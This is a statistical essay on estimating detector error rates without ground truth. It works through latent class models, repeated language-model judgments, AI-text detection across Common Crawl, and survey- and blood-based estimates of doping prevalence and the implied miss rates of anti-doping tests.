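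Keddie and colleagues generated 1,000 datasets for each of four scenarios: no dependence, dependence among infected people, dependence among uninfected people, and dependence in both groups. Where there was dependence, each person had a hidden characteristic, such as severity of disease, that affected all four antibody tests. The middle half of infected people then had sensitivities between 48% and 78%. Keddie and colleagues fitted five models to each dataset and measured bias and coverage, which is the share of datasets in which a 95% interval contained the true value.

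When test results were dependent among infected people, models that ignored this produced 95% intervals that contained the antibody tests' true sensitivities only about 80% of the time. These models also underestimated culture's specificity, and their intervals contained the true value less than 15% of the time, probably because infected people whom only culture detected looked like culture's false alarms. The model that treated culture as perfect underestimated the antibody tests' specificity by 10 to 20 percentage points, and its intervals never contained the true value.

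The estimated sensitivities of the antibody tests were nearly unbiased even when the model ignored dependence, but this result is only partly reassuring. Keddie and colleagues compared the estimates with the sensitivity for a typical infected person, which was 65%, rather than the average over all infected people, which was about 63%. A model that overstated the average by two points would therefore have appeared unbiased. The conditions were also favourable, because half of the people were infected and one test was independent of the others.

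Keddie and colleagues recommend allowing for dependence between tests among infected people, even when its presence is uncertain. In their simulation, doing so reduced precision by no more than 2% when the tests were independent. Models that also allowed for dependence among uninfected people were harder to fit. Depending on the scenario, between 3% and 13% of those runs failed checks on the fitting algorithm, and Keddie and colleagues excluded them from the results.

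In *Latent class multivariate probit and latent trait models for evaluating test accuracy*, Cerullo, Pinkney and colleagues (2025) criticised that study for using only one prior for the strength of dependence and an inefficient form of the model. They compared two models on data simulated in five ways. The latent trait model, the type Keddie and colleagues used, gives each person one hidden number that affects several tests. The multivariate probit model gives each pair of tests its own correlation, separately for people with and without the disease.

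The multivariate probit model performed better overall. The latent trait model did acceptably on data that fitted its assumptions, but it failed when some pairs of tests were much more strongly correlated than others, and was then sometimes less accurate than a model that assumed independence. Detectors may well have such uneven correlations if two come from one developer and a third from another. Errors in the modelled correlations mattered less when sensitivities were high, as one would expect, because good detectors miss few of the same cases.

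This flexibility requires a lot of data. With five detectors, the multivariate probit model has 31 unknowns (the prevalence, ten error rates and twenty correlations) and exactly 31 independent counts from which to estimate them. With four detectors, it has 21 unknowns and only 15 counts, so the estimates must depend partly on the priors or some other restriction. Cerullo and colleagues recommend restricting the correlations to plausible ranges, for example by ruling out negative values, but an analyst needs outside knowledge to choose those ranges.

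### Asking one language model ten times

Dependence is especially strong when the "detectors" are repeated answers from a single language model. Analysts often ask a model the same question several times and combine the answers as if each came from a separate judge. Zhang and Martinez (2025) tested this practice with seven models in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*. Each model judged whether the answers to 250 reasoning questions agreed with the correct ones, and people had already labelled every answer. The models judged each item ten times under each of three versions of the instructions, giving 52,500 judgments in all.

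If the correlation between two judgments of the same item is ρ, then N judgments carry as much information as

N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.8, ten judgments are worth 1.22 independent judgments, and no number of further judgments could raise that above 1.25. On the part of the benchmark with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, the correlations ranged from 0.50 to 0.93. Ten judgments were therefore worth between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ones.

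Zhang and Martinez first fitted the usual latent class model, which treats the ten judgments as independent given the truth. They fitted it in 42 settings, one for each combination of model, instructions and part of the benchmark. The false acceptance rate is the share of wrong answers that a model accepts, which is its miss rate if its job is to catch wrong answers. The latent class model's 95% interval for this rate excluded the value calculated from human labels in all 42 settings. The latent class model also underestimated the sum of the two error rates in every setting, typically by 31 percentage points.

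A language model asked to judge the same item ten times mostly repeats its answer. It accepts many items all ten times and rejects many others all ten times, whether or not it is right. Ten independent judges could agree this consistently only if they rarely made mistakes, so the usual statistical model, which assumes the answers are independent, estimates error rates close to zero.

Zhang and Martinez's alternative is a beta-binomial model, which gives each item its own probability of acceptance. Within each class (right answers and wrong answers), these probabilities follow a beta distribution, which can take many shapes between 0 and 1. One extra parameter, the correlation, determines how widely the probabilities vary. When the correlation is high, most items have a probability near 0 or 1, so even unanimous judgments can be wrong.

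| | Usual model | Beta-binomial model |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals containing the false acceptance rate, balanced part | 0 of 21 | 19 of 21 |
| Intervals containing the false acceptance rate, harder part | 0 of 21 | 12 of 21 |
| Average width of those intervals, balanced part | 4 points | 53 points |
| Settings where the total error rate was too low | 42 of 42 | 26 of 42 |

The beta-binomial model mainly corrects the false certainty. An interval 53 percentage points wide usually contains the true value, but it is too wide to be much use for estimating how often the judge errs. Seven of the nine failures on the harder part came from settings where the judge had to assess answers without seeing the correct ones, and accepted wrong answers at least as often as right ones. The beta-binomial model cannot represent such a judge because it assumes that the judge accepts right answers more often than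 wrong ones.

It also needs enough judgments of each item. With four, two different sets of error rates can predict the same results. Zhang and Martinez give two examples that match in this way. In the first, half of the answers are right and the judge accepts 15% of the wrong ones. In the second, a quarter are right and the judge accepts 38% of the wrong ones. Five judgments are enough to distinguish almost all such cases in principle, but a strong correlation still makes this difficult in practice. In a simulation with a correlation of 0.9 and ten judgments per item, the estimated total error rate averaged 19 percentage points below the true value of 25%, and the intervals contained the true value only 36% of the time.

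### Checking some items against the truth

A trusted check of some items can reveal dependence between detectors that their results alone cannot. If the checked items are a random sample, an analyst can count the true cases in it that both detectors missed. In a second paper, *On Estimating Diagnostic Accuracy From Studies With Multiple Raters and Partial Gold Standard Evaluation* (2008), Albert and Dodd analyzed checked and unchecked items together and found that this made it easier to choose between competing models.

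Zhang and Martinez measured the benefit in a simulation with 500 items, 30% of them true cases. A random 50 of the items had known labels, and the correlation between judgments was 0.5. The table gives the typical error (root mean squared error) in the estimated prevalence, in percentage points. A strong judge's acceptance rates for the two classes differ by 75 points, and a weak judge's differ by 20.

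| Information used | Strong judge | Weak judge |
|---|---|---|
| Judgments only | 8.3 | 31.8 |
| The 50 labels only | 6.8 | 6.5 |
| Judgments and labels | 3.7 | 6.4 |

With a strong judge, combining the two sources roughly halved the error. With a weak judge, nearly all the useful information came from the labels, and adding 5,000 judgments improved the estimate by only a tenth of a point. The simulation somewhat favours the combined method because the simulated data followed the beta-binomial model exactly.

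### Error rates from old pages and benchmarks

When nobody can check a random sample, outside data may supply the error rates. Visokay and colleagues wanted to know how many web pages contain AI-written or AI-edited text, but authorship is usually impossible to verify. They sampled 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, covering 2019 to August 2026. One detector, Open Pangram, scored all the pages, and another, Binoculars, scored those with English text.

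The false-positive rates come from 30 snapshots of the web from before 2022, when AI-written text was rare, so almost every flag on these pages was treated as a false alarm. As a check, Pangram 4 was run on 20,100 of the old pages. It flagged only two, neither of which was among the 1,593 that Open Pangram had flagged. Two detectors from the same developer can miss the same text, so this result is not independent proof, but widespread AI text on those pages would probably have produced more than two flags.

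The old pages came from the same source as the new ones. Visokay and colleagues had set Open Pangram's threshold to give a false-positive rate of 1% on human-written benchmark texts, but on the old web pages the rate was 4.5% for English-only pages and 28.5% for pages that mixed English with another language.

Sensitivity was harder to estimate, because nobody has a representative sample of web pages known to be AI-written. Visokay and colleagues used benchmarks instead, leaving out any that overlapped with a detector's training data. Including them would have raised the estimate of Open Pangram's sensitivity to fully AI-written English text from about 73% to 90%. Across the remaining benchmarks, its sensitivity to English text still ranged from 66% to 100%, and Binoculars' ranged from 36% to 73%. The statistical model includes this variation in its margins of error.

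The benchmark figures for Binoculars don't seem to apply to the web. Binoculars flagged only 8% to 13% of the pages that Open Pangram flagged in the most recent snapshots. Some of those pages were presumably Open Pangram's false alarms, but Binoculars' estimated sensitivity before 2022 was also close to its false-positive rate in the fitted model. The estimates therefore depend mostly on Open Pangram and on how well its benchmark sensitivity applies to real pages.

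Visokay and colleagues estimated that 23.6% of pages contained AI-written or AI-edited text in August 2026, with a 95% interval from 22.9% to 24.4%. They assumed that the two detectors' misses are independent, although the benchmarks show otherwise. They expect this assumption to make the estimate somewhat too low, but have not calculated by how much.

The estimate is more sensitive to another assumption in the main model, that each detector's error rates can change only once, after 2021, and then stay constant. A rise in flags after 2021 could mean more AI text or more false alarms, and the old pages cannot show which. In a trial on a smaller sample, Visokay and colleagues instead let the rates drift gradually. The two versions fitted about equally well, but gradual drift gave a final figure anywhere from 9% to 22%, depending on how much drift they allowed. The published interval is much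 narrower because it assumes a single change.

### When one item in 10,000 is a true case

Many detectors look for something much rarer than AI text, which is common on the web. In a latent class model, the information about true cases comes from the extra agreement those cases create between detectors. As in the closed-form solution, this agreement contributes a covariance of q(1 − q) × dA × dB, where q is the prevalence and dA and dB are each detector's sensitivity minus its false-positive rate.

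Suppose both gaps are 0.5 and both false-positive rates are 1%. At a prevalence of 10%, the covariance due to true cases is 0.0225. False alarms could not produce that much covariance, even if both detectors raised them on exactly the same items. At a prevalence of 1 in 10,000, the covariance due to true cases is only 0.000025.

Chance variation can easily hide such a small covariance. With n items, its standard error is about 0.01/√n, because nearly all flags are false alarms. For the covariance to be twice its standard error, n must be about 640,000. That many items would include 64 true cases, and both detectors would catch about 17 of them. Both would also flag about 64 innocent items by coincidence, typically give or take 8. The analyst would have to detect roughly 16 extra joint flags despite this variation, and would need far more data to estimate a miss rate with any precision.

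A larger sample doesn't help if the false alarms are even slightly dependent. A correlation of 0.0025 between them adds 0.000025 to the covariance, as much as all the true cases contribute. A population with no true cases could therefore show the same agreement. An analyst who knew the prevalence and the false-positive rates, but wrongly assumed independence, would attribute the doubled covariance to better detectors and estimate their sensitivity at about 72% instead of 51%.

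Correlations of this size are hard to rule out. On 1.77 million old English-language pages, Visokay and colleagues found a correlation of −0.002 between the false alarms of Open Pangram and Binoculars. They treated it as zero, which was reasonable because AI text is now common. But at a prevalence of 1 in 10,000, the same correlation would cancel most of the covariance due to true cases.

Ordinary differences between items can produce correlations this large. Among old pages in English, Binoculars raised false alarms on 6.9% of the shortest pages and 1.3% of the longest, while Open Pangram's rates were 3.7% and 5.9%. Even if the two detectors were independent among pages of similar length, these differences would give their false alarms an overall correlation of about −0.006. A characteristic that affected both detectors in the same direction could just as easily create a positive correlation,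 which could be mistaken for a sign of true cases.

Checking a random subset is also much less effective when true cases are rare. A random sample of 1,000 items would have about a 90% chance of containing none. Investigators could remove the false alarms by checking every flag, which means about 12,800 checks in the example of 640,000 items. They would confirm about 49 true cases if the detectors' misses were independent. Shared misses would remain a problem, as in capture-recapture.

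## Anti-doping: dividing detections by an independent estimate of prevalence

If someone can estimate the prevalence of true cases without using the detector, dividing the share of items confirmed by that prevalence gives the detector's sensitivity, without a second detector. Cases that both detectors would miss distort estimates based on overlap, but they don't affect this calculation. The prevalence estimate must cover the same kind of case, population and period as the detector's results. It must also be roughly right, which is hard to check when people have strong reasons to hide what they did.

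Anti-doping is a good field for trying this division because few athletes test positive, while several kinds of outside evidence suggest that many more dope. *Doping Prevalence in Sport from Indirect Estimation Models* (Sagoe, Cruyff and colleagues, 2026) puts the rate of positive tests at about 1% a year. Roughly 60% of positive tests end in a sanction, and some of the sanctioned athletes took the substance by accident.

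### The laboratory and the testing system

A laboratory's miss rate is the share of samples containing a prohibited substance that it reports as negative. A testing system's miss rate over a year is the share of that year's dopers whom no test caught. The two rates can be far apart because the system can also miss an athlete whom nobody tested, or who gave a sample after the substance had left the body.

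| | Athletes |
|---|---|
| Dope at some time in the year | 200 |
| Of these, give at least one sample | 120 |
| Of these, give a sample while traces remain | 24 |
| Of these, test positive | 18 |

The laboratory misses 6 of the 24 athletes whose samples contain traces, a miss rate of 25%. The testing system as a whole misses 182 of the 200 athletes who doped, or 91%. A perfect laboratory would lower the system's miss rate only to 88%.

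Dividing positive tests by the number of athletes who doped gives the detection rate of the anti-doping system as a whole. Calculating the laboratory's detection rate also requires knowing how many samples contained traces of a drug. Controlled dosing studies, in which volunteers take a known drug, are better suited to measuring the laboratory's rate.

### How the unrelated-question survey works

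Asking athletes directly produces estimates that are plainly too low. In a German study by Striegel, Ulrich and Simon, 0.2% of athletes admitted doping when asked directly, while 0.81% of official tests on German athletes were positive. Dividing 0.81% by 0.2% would give the testing system a sensitivity of about 400%.

Surveys can encourage honesty by making it impossible for anyone to know what a given answer means. Ulrich, Pope and colleagues (2018), in *Doping in Two Elite Athletics Competitions Assessed by Randomized-Response Surveys*, used a method from 1969 called the unrelated-question model. Each athlete worked through these steps on a tablet computer:

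1. Think of someone close to you whose date of birth you know.
2. If the date falls between the 1st and the 10th of a month, answer a harmless question: was this person born between January and June?
3. If it falls on the 11th or later, answer the sensitive question: have you knowingly broken anti-doping rules by using a prohibited substance or method in the past 12 months?
4. Press "yes" or "no".

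The tablet records the answer but not the birthday, so the researchers cannot tell which question the athlete answered. Because a clean athlete has about a 16% chance of having to press "yes", a "yes" never proves doping.

The researchers do know roughly how often each question comes up. The first ten days of the twelve months make up 120 of the 365.25 days in an average year, so the probability p of getting the sensitive question is 245.25/365.25, or 0.671. Let λ be the share of all athletes who press "yes", πN the share of "yes" answers to the harmless question, and πS the share of athletes who doped. Then

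λ = p × πS + (1 − p) × πN,

and rearranging gives

πS = (λ − (1 − p) × πN) / p.

With πN = 0.5, a result of 45.7% "yes" answers implies (0.457 − 0.329 × 0.5) / 0.671, or 43.6% who doped.

The standard error of the estimate is √(λ(1 − λ)/n) / p, where n is the number of athletes. For 1,203 athletes, it is 2.1 percentage points. If athletes had answered a direct question honestly, about 540 of them would have been enough for the same precision, so the masking loses more than half of the information.

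### Two competitions in 2011

Ulrich and colleagues surveyed 2,167 athletes at the World Championships in Athletics in Daegu, South Korea, in August 2011 and the Pan-Arab Games in Doha, Qatar, that December. About 93% of the athletes they approached took part. The World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA) paid for the study, and negotiations among WADA, the researchers and the international athletics federation delayed publication for nearly six years.

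| | World Championships | Pan-Arab Games |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated past-year doping | 43.6% | 57.1% |
| 95% interval | 39.4% to 47.9% | 52.4% to 61.8% |
| Athletes tested at the event | 440 | 670 |
| Positive tests | 2 (0.5%) | 24 (3.6%) |

Athletes who answered very quickly gave more "yes" answers than the rest. They had already pressed "yes" twice to start the survey and may have kept pressing it. When Ulrich and colleagues removed the fastest 30% or more, the estimates fell to 30–31% at the World Championships and 45–49% at the Pan-Arab Games. They treat these figures as lower limits.

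Ulrich and colleagues also considered other ways athletes might have ignored the instructions. The estimate would be too low if a doper declined to take part, lied in answer to the sensitive question, or pretended to have drawn the harmless one. Random button-pressing would pull the estimate towards 50%, but they calculate that the bias would be less than two percentage points if 20% of athletes did this.

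That figure holds only because their estimates are close to 50%. If the true prevalence were 5%, the same 20% of random answers would raise the estimate to 14%. Even so, random answers cannot explain much of the result at the World Championships. Nearly four-fifths of the athletes would have had to answer at random to turn a true prevalence of 21% into an estimate of 43.6%. At the Pan-Arab Games, random answers could not have raised an estimate from below 50% to 57%.

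As a check, athletes at the Pan-Arab Games also answered a question in the same format about taking vitamin, mineral and herbal supplements. Estimated use was 70%, or 64–65% without the fast responders. A meta-analysis of other studies had found average use of 69% among male elite athletes and 71% among female ones. The match suggests that most athletes understood the procedure. It is weaker evidence that they answered the doping question honestly, since few people feel a need to lie about taking supplements.

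### Counting true statements instead

The same research project tried a second survey, the single sample count. It shows each athlete five statements and asks only how many are true. Four are about birthdays, such as "the birthday falls in the second half of the year", and each is true about half the time. The fifth is that the athlete has knowingly doped in the past 12 months. An athlete with two true birthday statements answers "2" if clean and "3" if not. The answers 0 and 5 share one button because a separate "5" would be an admission of doping.

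If everyone follows the instructions, the average number of true statements is 2 plus the share of athletes who doped. An average of 2.2 would mean a prevalence of 20%. The actual averages, with the shared button counted as 0, were 1.80 at the World Championships and 1.95 at the Pan-Arab Games, which would imply a negative prevalence at both events.

The answers on the shared button, which is for zero or five true statements, show that some athletes did not follow the instructions. A clean athlete has a 1 in 16 chance of having zero, and a doper has a 1 in 16 chance of having five, so the button should receive 6.25% of answers whatever the prevalence. It received 12.8% at the World Championships and 8.1% at the Pan-Arab Games.

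Petróczi, Cruyff and colleagues reanalysed these counts in *Hidden figures* (2022), using several models of non-compliance. Petróczi had led the development of the single sample count and co-authored the 2018 paper. In the 2022 paper's preferred model, some athletes ignore the statements and choose a safe-looking answer at random from "0 or 5", "1" and "2", and everyone else counts correctly.

This model estimates past-year doping at 21.2% (95% interval 12.5% to 30.0%) at the World Championships and 10.6% (2.9% to 18.4%) at the Pan-Arab Games. Its estimates of non-compliance are 31.9% and 9.9%, respectively. The intervals come from the corrected tables in Petróczi and colleagues' *Corrigendum* (2023). The correction changed one rejected model's result and some supplementary figures, but neither main estimate.

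A different model, in which nobody doped and 17% of athletes chose their answers at random, fitted the Pan-Arab Games data better. Petróczi and colleagues set it aside because a complete absence of doping was implausible. That was sensible, but it means their choice of which estimate to publish depended on outside knowledge as well as the survey data.

### Evasion or poor counting?

Ulrich, Cléret and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing the Prevalence of Doping Among Elite Athletes*, replied with another explanation for the low counts. Athletes had to add up the true statements in their heads and remember the total until the next screen. Some may have lost count, and others may have left statements out on purpose. Their model gives each true birthday statement a probability of being counted, estimated from the data at about 70% to 80%.

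The next table compares this undercounting model with Petróczi and colleagues' evasion model. Misfit is the G² statistic, which measures how far each model's predicted counts are from the observed counts, so a lower value means a better fit.

| | World Championships, doping | Pan-Arab Games, doping | Pan-Arab Games, supplements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evasion model, estimate | 21.2% | 10.6% | 8.6% |
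| Evasion model, misfit | 20.6 | 15.5 | 18.7 |
| Undercounting model, estimate | 36.7% | 39.9% | 55.3% |
| Undercounting model, misfit | 35.0 | 6.3 | 10.6 |
| Unrelated-question survey | 43.6% | 57.1% | 70.1% |

The total misfit is 54.9 for the evasion model and 51.9 for the undercounting model, so neither has a clear advantage overall. The evasion model fits better at the World Championships and the undercounting model at the Pan-Arab Games. Neither fits well, since all six misfit values are above 6. Each model uses two unknowns to explain four independent counts, and a correct model would have a misfit above 6 only about one time in twenty.

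Even a good fit would not have shown which model was right. Ulrich and colleagues generated expected answers for 1,000 imaginary athletes, 55% of whom doped, under the undercounting model. The evasion model fit those answers almost perfectly, with a misfit of 1.2, but estimated prevalence at 11.2%. Latent class models have the same weakness when they use different kinds of dependence to explain the same test results.

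The answers to the supplement question are strong evidence against the evasion model. The estimate of supplement use, 8.6%, is far below the 70% in other studies of elite athletes. Petróczi and colleagues suggest that athletes may have misunderstood the question, or that its wording left out some nutritional products. But they also examined 653 doping-control forms, on which athletes list what they took in the previous three days. About 37% mentioned supplements, vitamins or herbal preparations, and use over a whole year can hardly be lower.

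The undercounting model gives a more plausible 55.3%. Ulrich and colleagues describe its estimates as lower limits, because athletes might also leave the doping statement out of the count. If they counted it only 75% of the time, the doping estimates would rise to 48.9% and 53.2%. Nobody has measured how often athletes count a statement they have reason to conceal, so the close match between these higher estimates and the unrelated-question survey is not independent confirmation.

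### Objections to the higher estimates

Petróczi and colleagues offer two explanations for why the estimate from the unrelated-question survey might be too high. The first is that in some countries many births go unrecorded, and officials enter 1 January on forms when they don't know the date. An athlete who thinks of someone with that birthday gets the harmless question and truthfully answers "yes".

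If the evasion model's estimates were correct and everyone followed the instructions, about 22% of the people whom athletes thought of at the World Championships would need a 1 January birthday, as would about 41% at the Pan-Arab Games. The 41% share would also have inflated the supplement estimate. Correcting for it would reduce that estimate from 70% to 33%, below the share who listed supplements for just three days. Birthdays alone are therefore an unlikely explanation at the Pan-Arab Games.

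Birthdays on 1 January are a more serious concern at the World Championships, where 22% is less extreme and there was no supplement question. Petróczi and colleagues argue that these birthdays affect the single sample count less because two of its statements raise the count and two lower it. That is true at the Pan-Arab Games, but at the World Championships all four birthday statements are false for 1 January, so these birthdays would have lowered the count and looked like evasion. Both surveys at that event could be wrong for the same reason.

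Their second explanation is that athletes could choose whose birthday to use. Someone uncomfortable with the doping question could switch to a person born early in the month without lying. If many athletes did this, the estimate would move towards 50%, the expected share of "yes" answers to the harmless question. This could raise the World Championships figure but, as Petróczi and colleagues acknowledge, it cannot explain an estimate above 50%.

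A British study by James and colleagues makes the high estimates harder to accept. They gave club-level athletes both kinds of survey and also asked them how many dopers they knew.

| Method | Past-year doping |
|---|---|
| Unrelated question | 55.4% |
| Single sample count | 12.8% |
| Athletes' contacts, known to dope | 3.9% |
| Athletes' contacts, suspected of doping | 21.4% |

For supplements meant to boost hormones, the unrelated question and the single sample count gave similar answers, 59.4% and 62.6%. Ulrich and colleagues say other surveys gave lower figures because most covered regional or national events, where less is at stake. By that reasoning, British club athletes should dope less than athletes at a world championship, but the unrelated-question survey gave a higher figure for the club athletes. Britain has good birth records, so missing birth dates are unlikely to explain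 the higher figure.

The single sample count with the evasion model gives a figure for supplement use in Doha that looks impossible, and the unrelated-question survey gives a surprisingly high one for doping in British clubs. Until someone tests the surveys on athletes whose drug use is known from hair or blood samples, as Petróczi and colleagues propose, it's safer to divide detections by each set of estimates and report both results.

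### What the surveys imply about misses

The miss rates in this table are calculated from the published figures; the survey papers do not report them. Each calculation divides the share of tested athletes who were positive at the event by the estimated prevalence of doping in the past year.

| Event and prevalence estimate | Prevalence | Implied sensitivity | Implied miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
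| World Championships, unrelated question | 43.6% | 1.0% | 99% |
| World Championships, undercounting model | 36.7% | 1.2% | 99% |
| World Championships, evasion model | 21.2% | 2.1% | 98% |
| Pan-Arab Games, unrelated question | 57.1% | 6.3% | 94% |
| Pan-Arab Games, undercounting model | 39.9% | 9.0% | 91% |
| Pan-Arab Games, evasion model | 10.6% | 34% | 66% |

The dispute over prevalence barely affects the miss rate at the World Championships, where halving the prevalence only raises the sensitivity from 1% to 2%. It matters much more at the Pan-Arab Games, because the 3.6% of athletes who tested positive are a substantial fraction of the 10.6% estimated to have doped. The implied miss rate there runs from about 80% at the top of the evasion model's 95% interval to zero at the bottom, where the estimated prevalence of 2.9% is lower than the share of athletes who tested positive.

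Chance also affects the number of positive tests. Only two of 440 athletes tested positive, so the 95% interval for the positive rate extends up to about 1.6%. At that rate, with a prevalence of 21.2%, the miss rate at the World Championships would be 92% instead of 98%. A larger survey would do little to narrow this range, since most of the uncertainty arises because there were so few positive tests.

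The surveys also cover a whole year, while the positive tests come from samples taken at a single event. An athlete who used steroids in winter and stopped in spring counts in the denominator but may have had nothing left to detect in August. If only one in a hundred of the athletes who had doped still carried traces in Daegu, a perfect laboratory would have found about as few positives as the actual tests did.

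Tests during the rest of the year gave the system more chances to catch athletes who doped. If an athlete has a 6% chance of being caught at each test and takes five tests, the chance of being caught at least once is just over a quarter, provided the tests are independent. They probably aren't, because an athlete who has learned how to pass one test can use the same method at the next. The implied miss rates therefore probably overstate how often the system misses a doping athlete over a year, by an unknown amount, and they can't be read as laboratory error rates.

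Other mismatches make the testing look better than it was. A positive test can result from a contaminated supplement, whereas the surveys asked only about knowing violations. Officials also tested only about a quarter of the athletes registered at the World Championships and a fifth of those at the Pan-Arab Games. If they concentrated on athletes more likely to dope, prevalence was higher among those tested than in the surveys, and the miss rate was higher than estimated.

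The division also doesn't show which drugs or methods escape detection. *Erythropoiesis-Targeted Doping in Sports*, a 2026 review of drugs that increase red blood cells, compares the 2018 survey estimates with the positive-test rates but notes that the surveys asked about all prohibited substances and methods together. A system that caught every steroid user but no one who used blood transfusions could have the same overall miss rate as one that caught a few of each.

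### Estimating prevalence from blood

Blood measurements provide an estimate of prevalence that doesn't depend on athletes' honesty. Blood doping increases the number of red cells through transfusions or drugs such as erythropoietin (EPO), a hormone that stimulates their production. A high reading seldom proves that a particular athlete doped, because readings vary among healthy people, but if a group has more high readings than natural variation would explain, that can show that some of its members doped.

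Sottas and colleagues illustrate this with haemoglobin, the protein in red cells that carries oxygen. Among undoped white male endurance athletes living at low altitude, haemoglobin averages 146 grams per litre, with a standard deviation of 9. In a group of 200 such athletes, about 4 should have a value above 164, though the number could range from 1 to 9 by chance. If 30 of the 200 have values that high, chance doesn't explain between 21 and 29 of them. Once rare illnesses are ruled out, doping is the most likely explanation, which suggests that 11% to 15% of the group doped, although nobody knows which of the 30 athletes did.

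Their actual method uses the Abnormal Blood Profile Score, which combines seven blood measurements into one number that tends to be higher after blood doping. It treats the athletes as a mixture of two groups, clean and doped. For any score x, let F0(x) be the share of clean athletes who score x or less, F1(x) the same share for doped athletes, and F(x) the share for everyone tested. If a proportion q are doped,

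F(x) = (1 − q) × F0(x) + q × F1(x),

and therefore

F0(x) − F(x) = q × (F0(x) − F1(x)).

At every score, the gap between the clean curve and the observed curve is q times the gap between the clean and doped curves. Adding up these gaps over all scores gives two areas, and their ratio is q:

q = area between clean and observed curves / area between clean and doped curves.

When one curve lies entirely to the right of another, the area between them equals the difference between their average scores. So if doping raises a person's score by 1 point on average, and the group's average is 0.18 points above the clean average, 18% of the group are doped.

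The result depends on how much doping is assumed to raise the score. Sottas and colleagues took their doped curve from trials of small doses of EPO. An estimate of 18% would correspond to a true prevalence of 36% if athletes used a method that raised the score by only half as much, or 9% if their method raised it by twice as much.

They also calculated a minimum for q that doesn't require a doped curve. The gap between F0 and F1 can't exceed 1, so the largest gap between the clean and observed curves is a minimum for q. For men from one country, which they call country A, the minimum was 48% and the ratio of areas gave 78%. Across all 7,289 samples, taken from 2,737 track and field athletes between 2001 and 2009, both methods gave 14%.

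Both methods still need an accurate clean curve, and there is some evidence that this one was accurate. None of 84 samples from women in a group of countries that included country D had a score above zero, and the group's scores closely matched the clean curve. In country A, 19 of 67 women's samples were above zero. When Sottas and colleagues used the first group instead of their model as the clean reference, they estimated a prevalence of 43% in country A, close to the 45-point difference between countries A and D in the main analysis. Transport or handling errors are unlikely to explain the difference between the groups, because both went through the same procedures.

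Their 14% is a share of samples rather than athletes. Officials took more samples from athletes with abnormal results, which raises the share of samples that look doped. But an athlete who doped before major competitions would have given some normal samples in between, which lowers it. A share of athletes therefore cannot be divided by this figure.

### Every athlete at two world championships

A later study, *Prevalence Estimate of Blood Doping in Elite Track and Field Athletes* (Faiss, Saugy and colleagues, 2020), avoided that problem by using one blood sample from each athlete. It analysed 1,808 samples from the 2011 World Championships in Daegu and 1,875 from the 2013 championships in Moscow. It used the ratio of areas, again with a doped curve based on low doses of EPO, and reported results for athletes who ran or walked 800 metres or more.

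| | 2011 | 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| Endurance athletes | 569 | 653 |
| Estimated blood doping | 18% | 15% |
| 95% interval | 14% to 22% | 12% to 19% |

In 2011, athletics introduced the Athlete Biological Passport, which tracks each athlete's blood values over time. Faiss and colleagues expected it to reduce doping, but the fall from 18% to 15% was small enough to be due to chance.

Scores in Moscow were 0.16 points lower on average, and Faiss and colleagues removed this difference before comparing the two years because they saw no biological reason for it. Most of the difference probably came from measurement, since different laboratories had analysed the samples and about two-thirds of the athletes were in events where blood doping helps less. But if all groups had reduced their doping, the correction would have hidden part of that reduction.

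Altitude is another source of error, since living high up also increases red cells. There was no record of where athletes had trained before the 2011 championships, so the clean curve was based on the assumption that half of the endurance athletes came from above 1,000 metres. If more than half had trained at altitude, some of the apparent doping was a natural response to thin air.

Estimates for individual countries in 2011 ranged from 0% to 89%. The highest came from 19 athletes and had an interval from 63% to 114%, which includes impossible values. Other intervals extended below zero. Small groups give imprecise estimates, so the overall figures are much more reliable than the national ones.

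Petróczi and colleagues note that 18% aligns well with their survey estimate of 21.2% for the same championships, but the two figures are not directly comparable. The blood figure covers one type of doping among endurance athletes, who made up 31% of those tested, while the survey covers every type among all athletes. If nobody in the other events had doped, 18% of endurance athletes would be about 6% of all athletes tested. The blood data therefore support a minimum of roughly 6% for all doping, which is compatible with both 21% and 44%.

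If at least 6% of athletes were doped and 0.5% of those tested were positive, tests detected at most about 8% of doped athletes at the 2011 championships, which implies a miss rate of at least 92%. This estimate has less of a timing mismatch, because blood values reflect the preceding weeks rather than the whole year. It relies on the assumed EPO curve and only two positive tests, but it doesn't depend on athletes telling the truth.

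### Pooled surveys

Sagoe and colleagues, several of whom had also worked on the 2022 paper, combined 34 studies that used masked survey questions, including both sets of estimates from 2011. Their pooled estimate of past-year doping among competitive athletes was 14.1% (95% interval 8.9% to 21.1%) in samples covering several sports and 12.7% (5.6% to 24.5%) in samples from a single sport.

Dividing a positive rate of 1% by a prevalence of 14.1% gives a detection rate of about 7%, so the miss rate is 93%. The interval for prevalence gives a range from 89% to 95%. Both rates now cover a year, which removes one problem with the earlier calculation. The populations match less well, because most of the surveys took place in Europe and some covered students or local competitors, whom anti-doping agencies seldom test.

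Non-compliance makes the estimate far more uncertain than the interval suggests. In the studies that estimated it, an average of 28.8% of participants did not follow the instructions. Suppose the same share ignored them in a survey with the 2011 unrelated-question design. If those people answered at random and nobody had doped, the survey would report a prevalence of 14.4%. If they were all dopers who always pressed "no", an estimate of 14.1% would correspond to a true prevalence of about 50%. The pooled figure could therefore reflect almost no doping or doping by half of athletes, depending on who ignored the instructions.

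Some of the pooled studies used designs that estimate the share of "cheaters", people who evade the question, but don't show whether those people doped. Sagoe and colleagues counted half of these cheaters as dopers, with no evidence for one half over any other fraction. Petróczi, Sagoe and colleagues (2026) found published estimates from 0% to 57.1% in *Charting the Scientific Landscape of Indirect Estimation Models in Doping Prevalence Research*, and recommended treating them as "bounded indicators", not definitive rates.

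*Doping Prevalence among U.S. Elite Athletes Subject to Drug Testing*, a 2024 survey, found no difference in doping between sports that the US Anti-Doping Agency considers high-risk and low-risk. Athletes in the highest-risk group usually face the most tests, and the paper suggests that this testing may have kept doping down. If so, a testing programme could prevent a great deal of doping while still missing a large share of the athletes who dope anyway. But the survey relied on self-reports, and athletes under closer surveillance may have been less willing to admit doping.

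### Overlap between doping tests

The survey and blood-marker studies do not apply capture-recapture or a conventional latent class model to the doping tests themselves. The ratio of areas is closely related to a latent class model, because it also divides athletes into two hidden groups, clean and doped. But it takes the distribution for each group from outside data, since each athlete has only one blood score and the distributions can't be inferred from agreement between tests.

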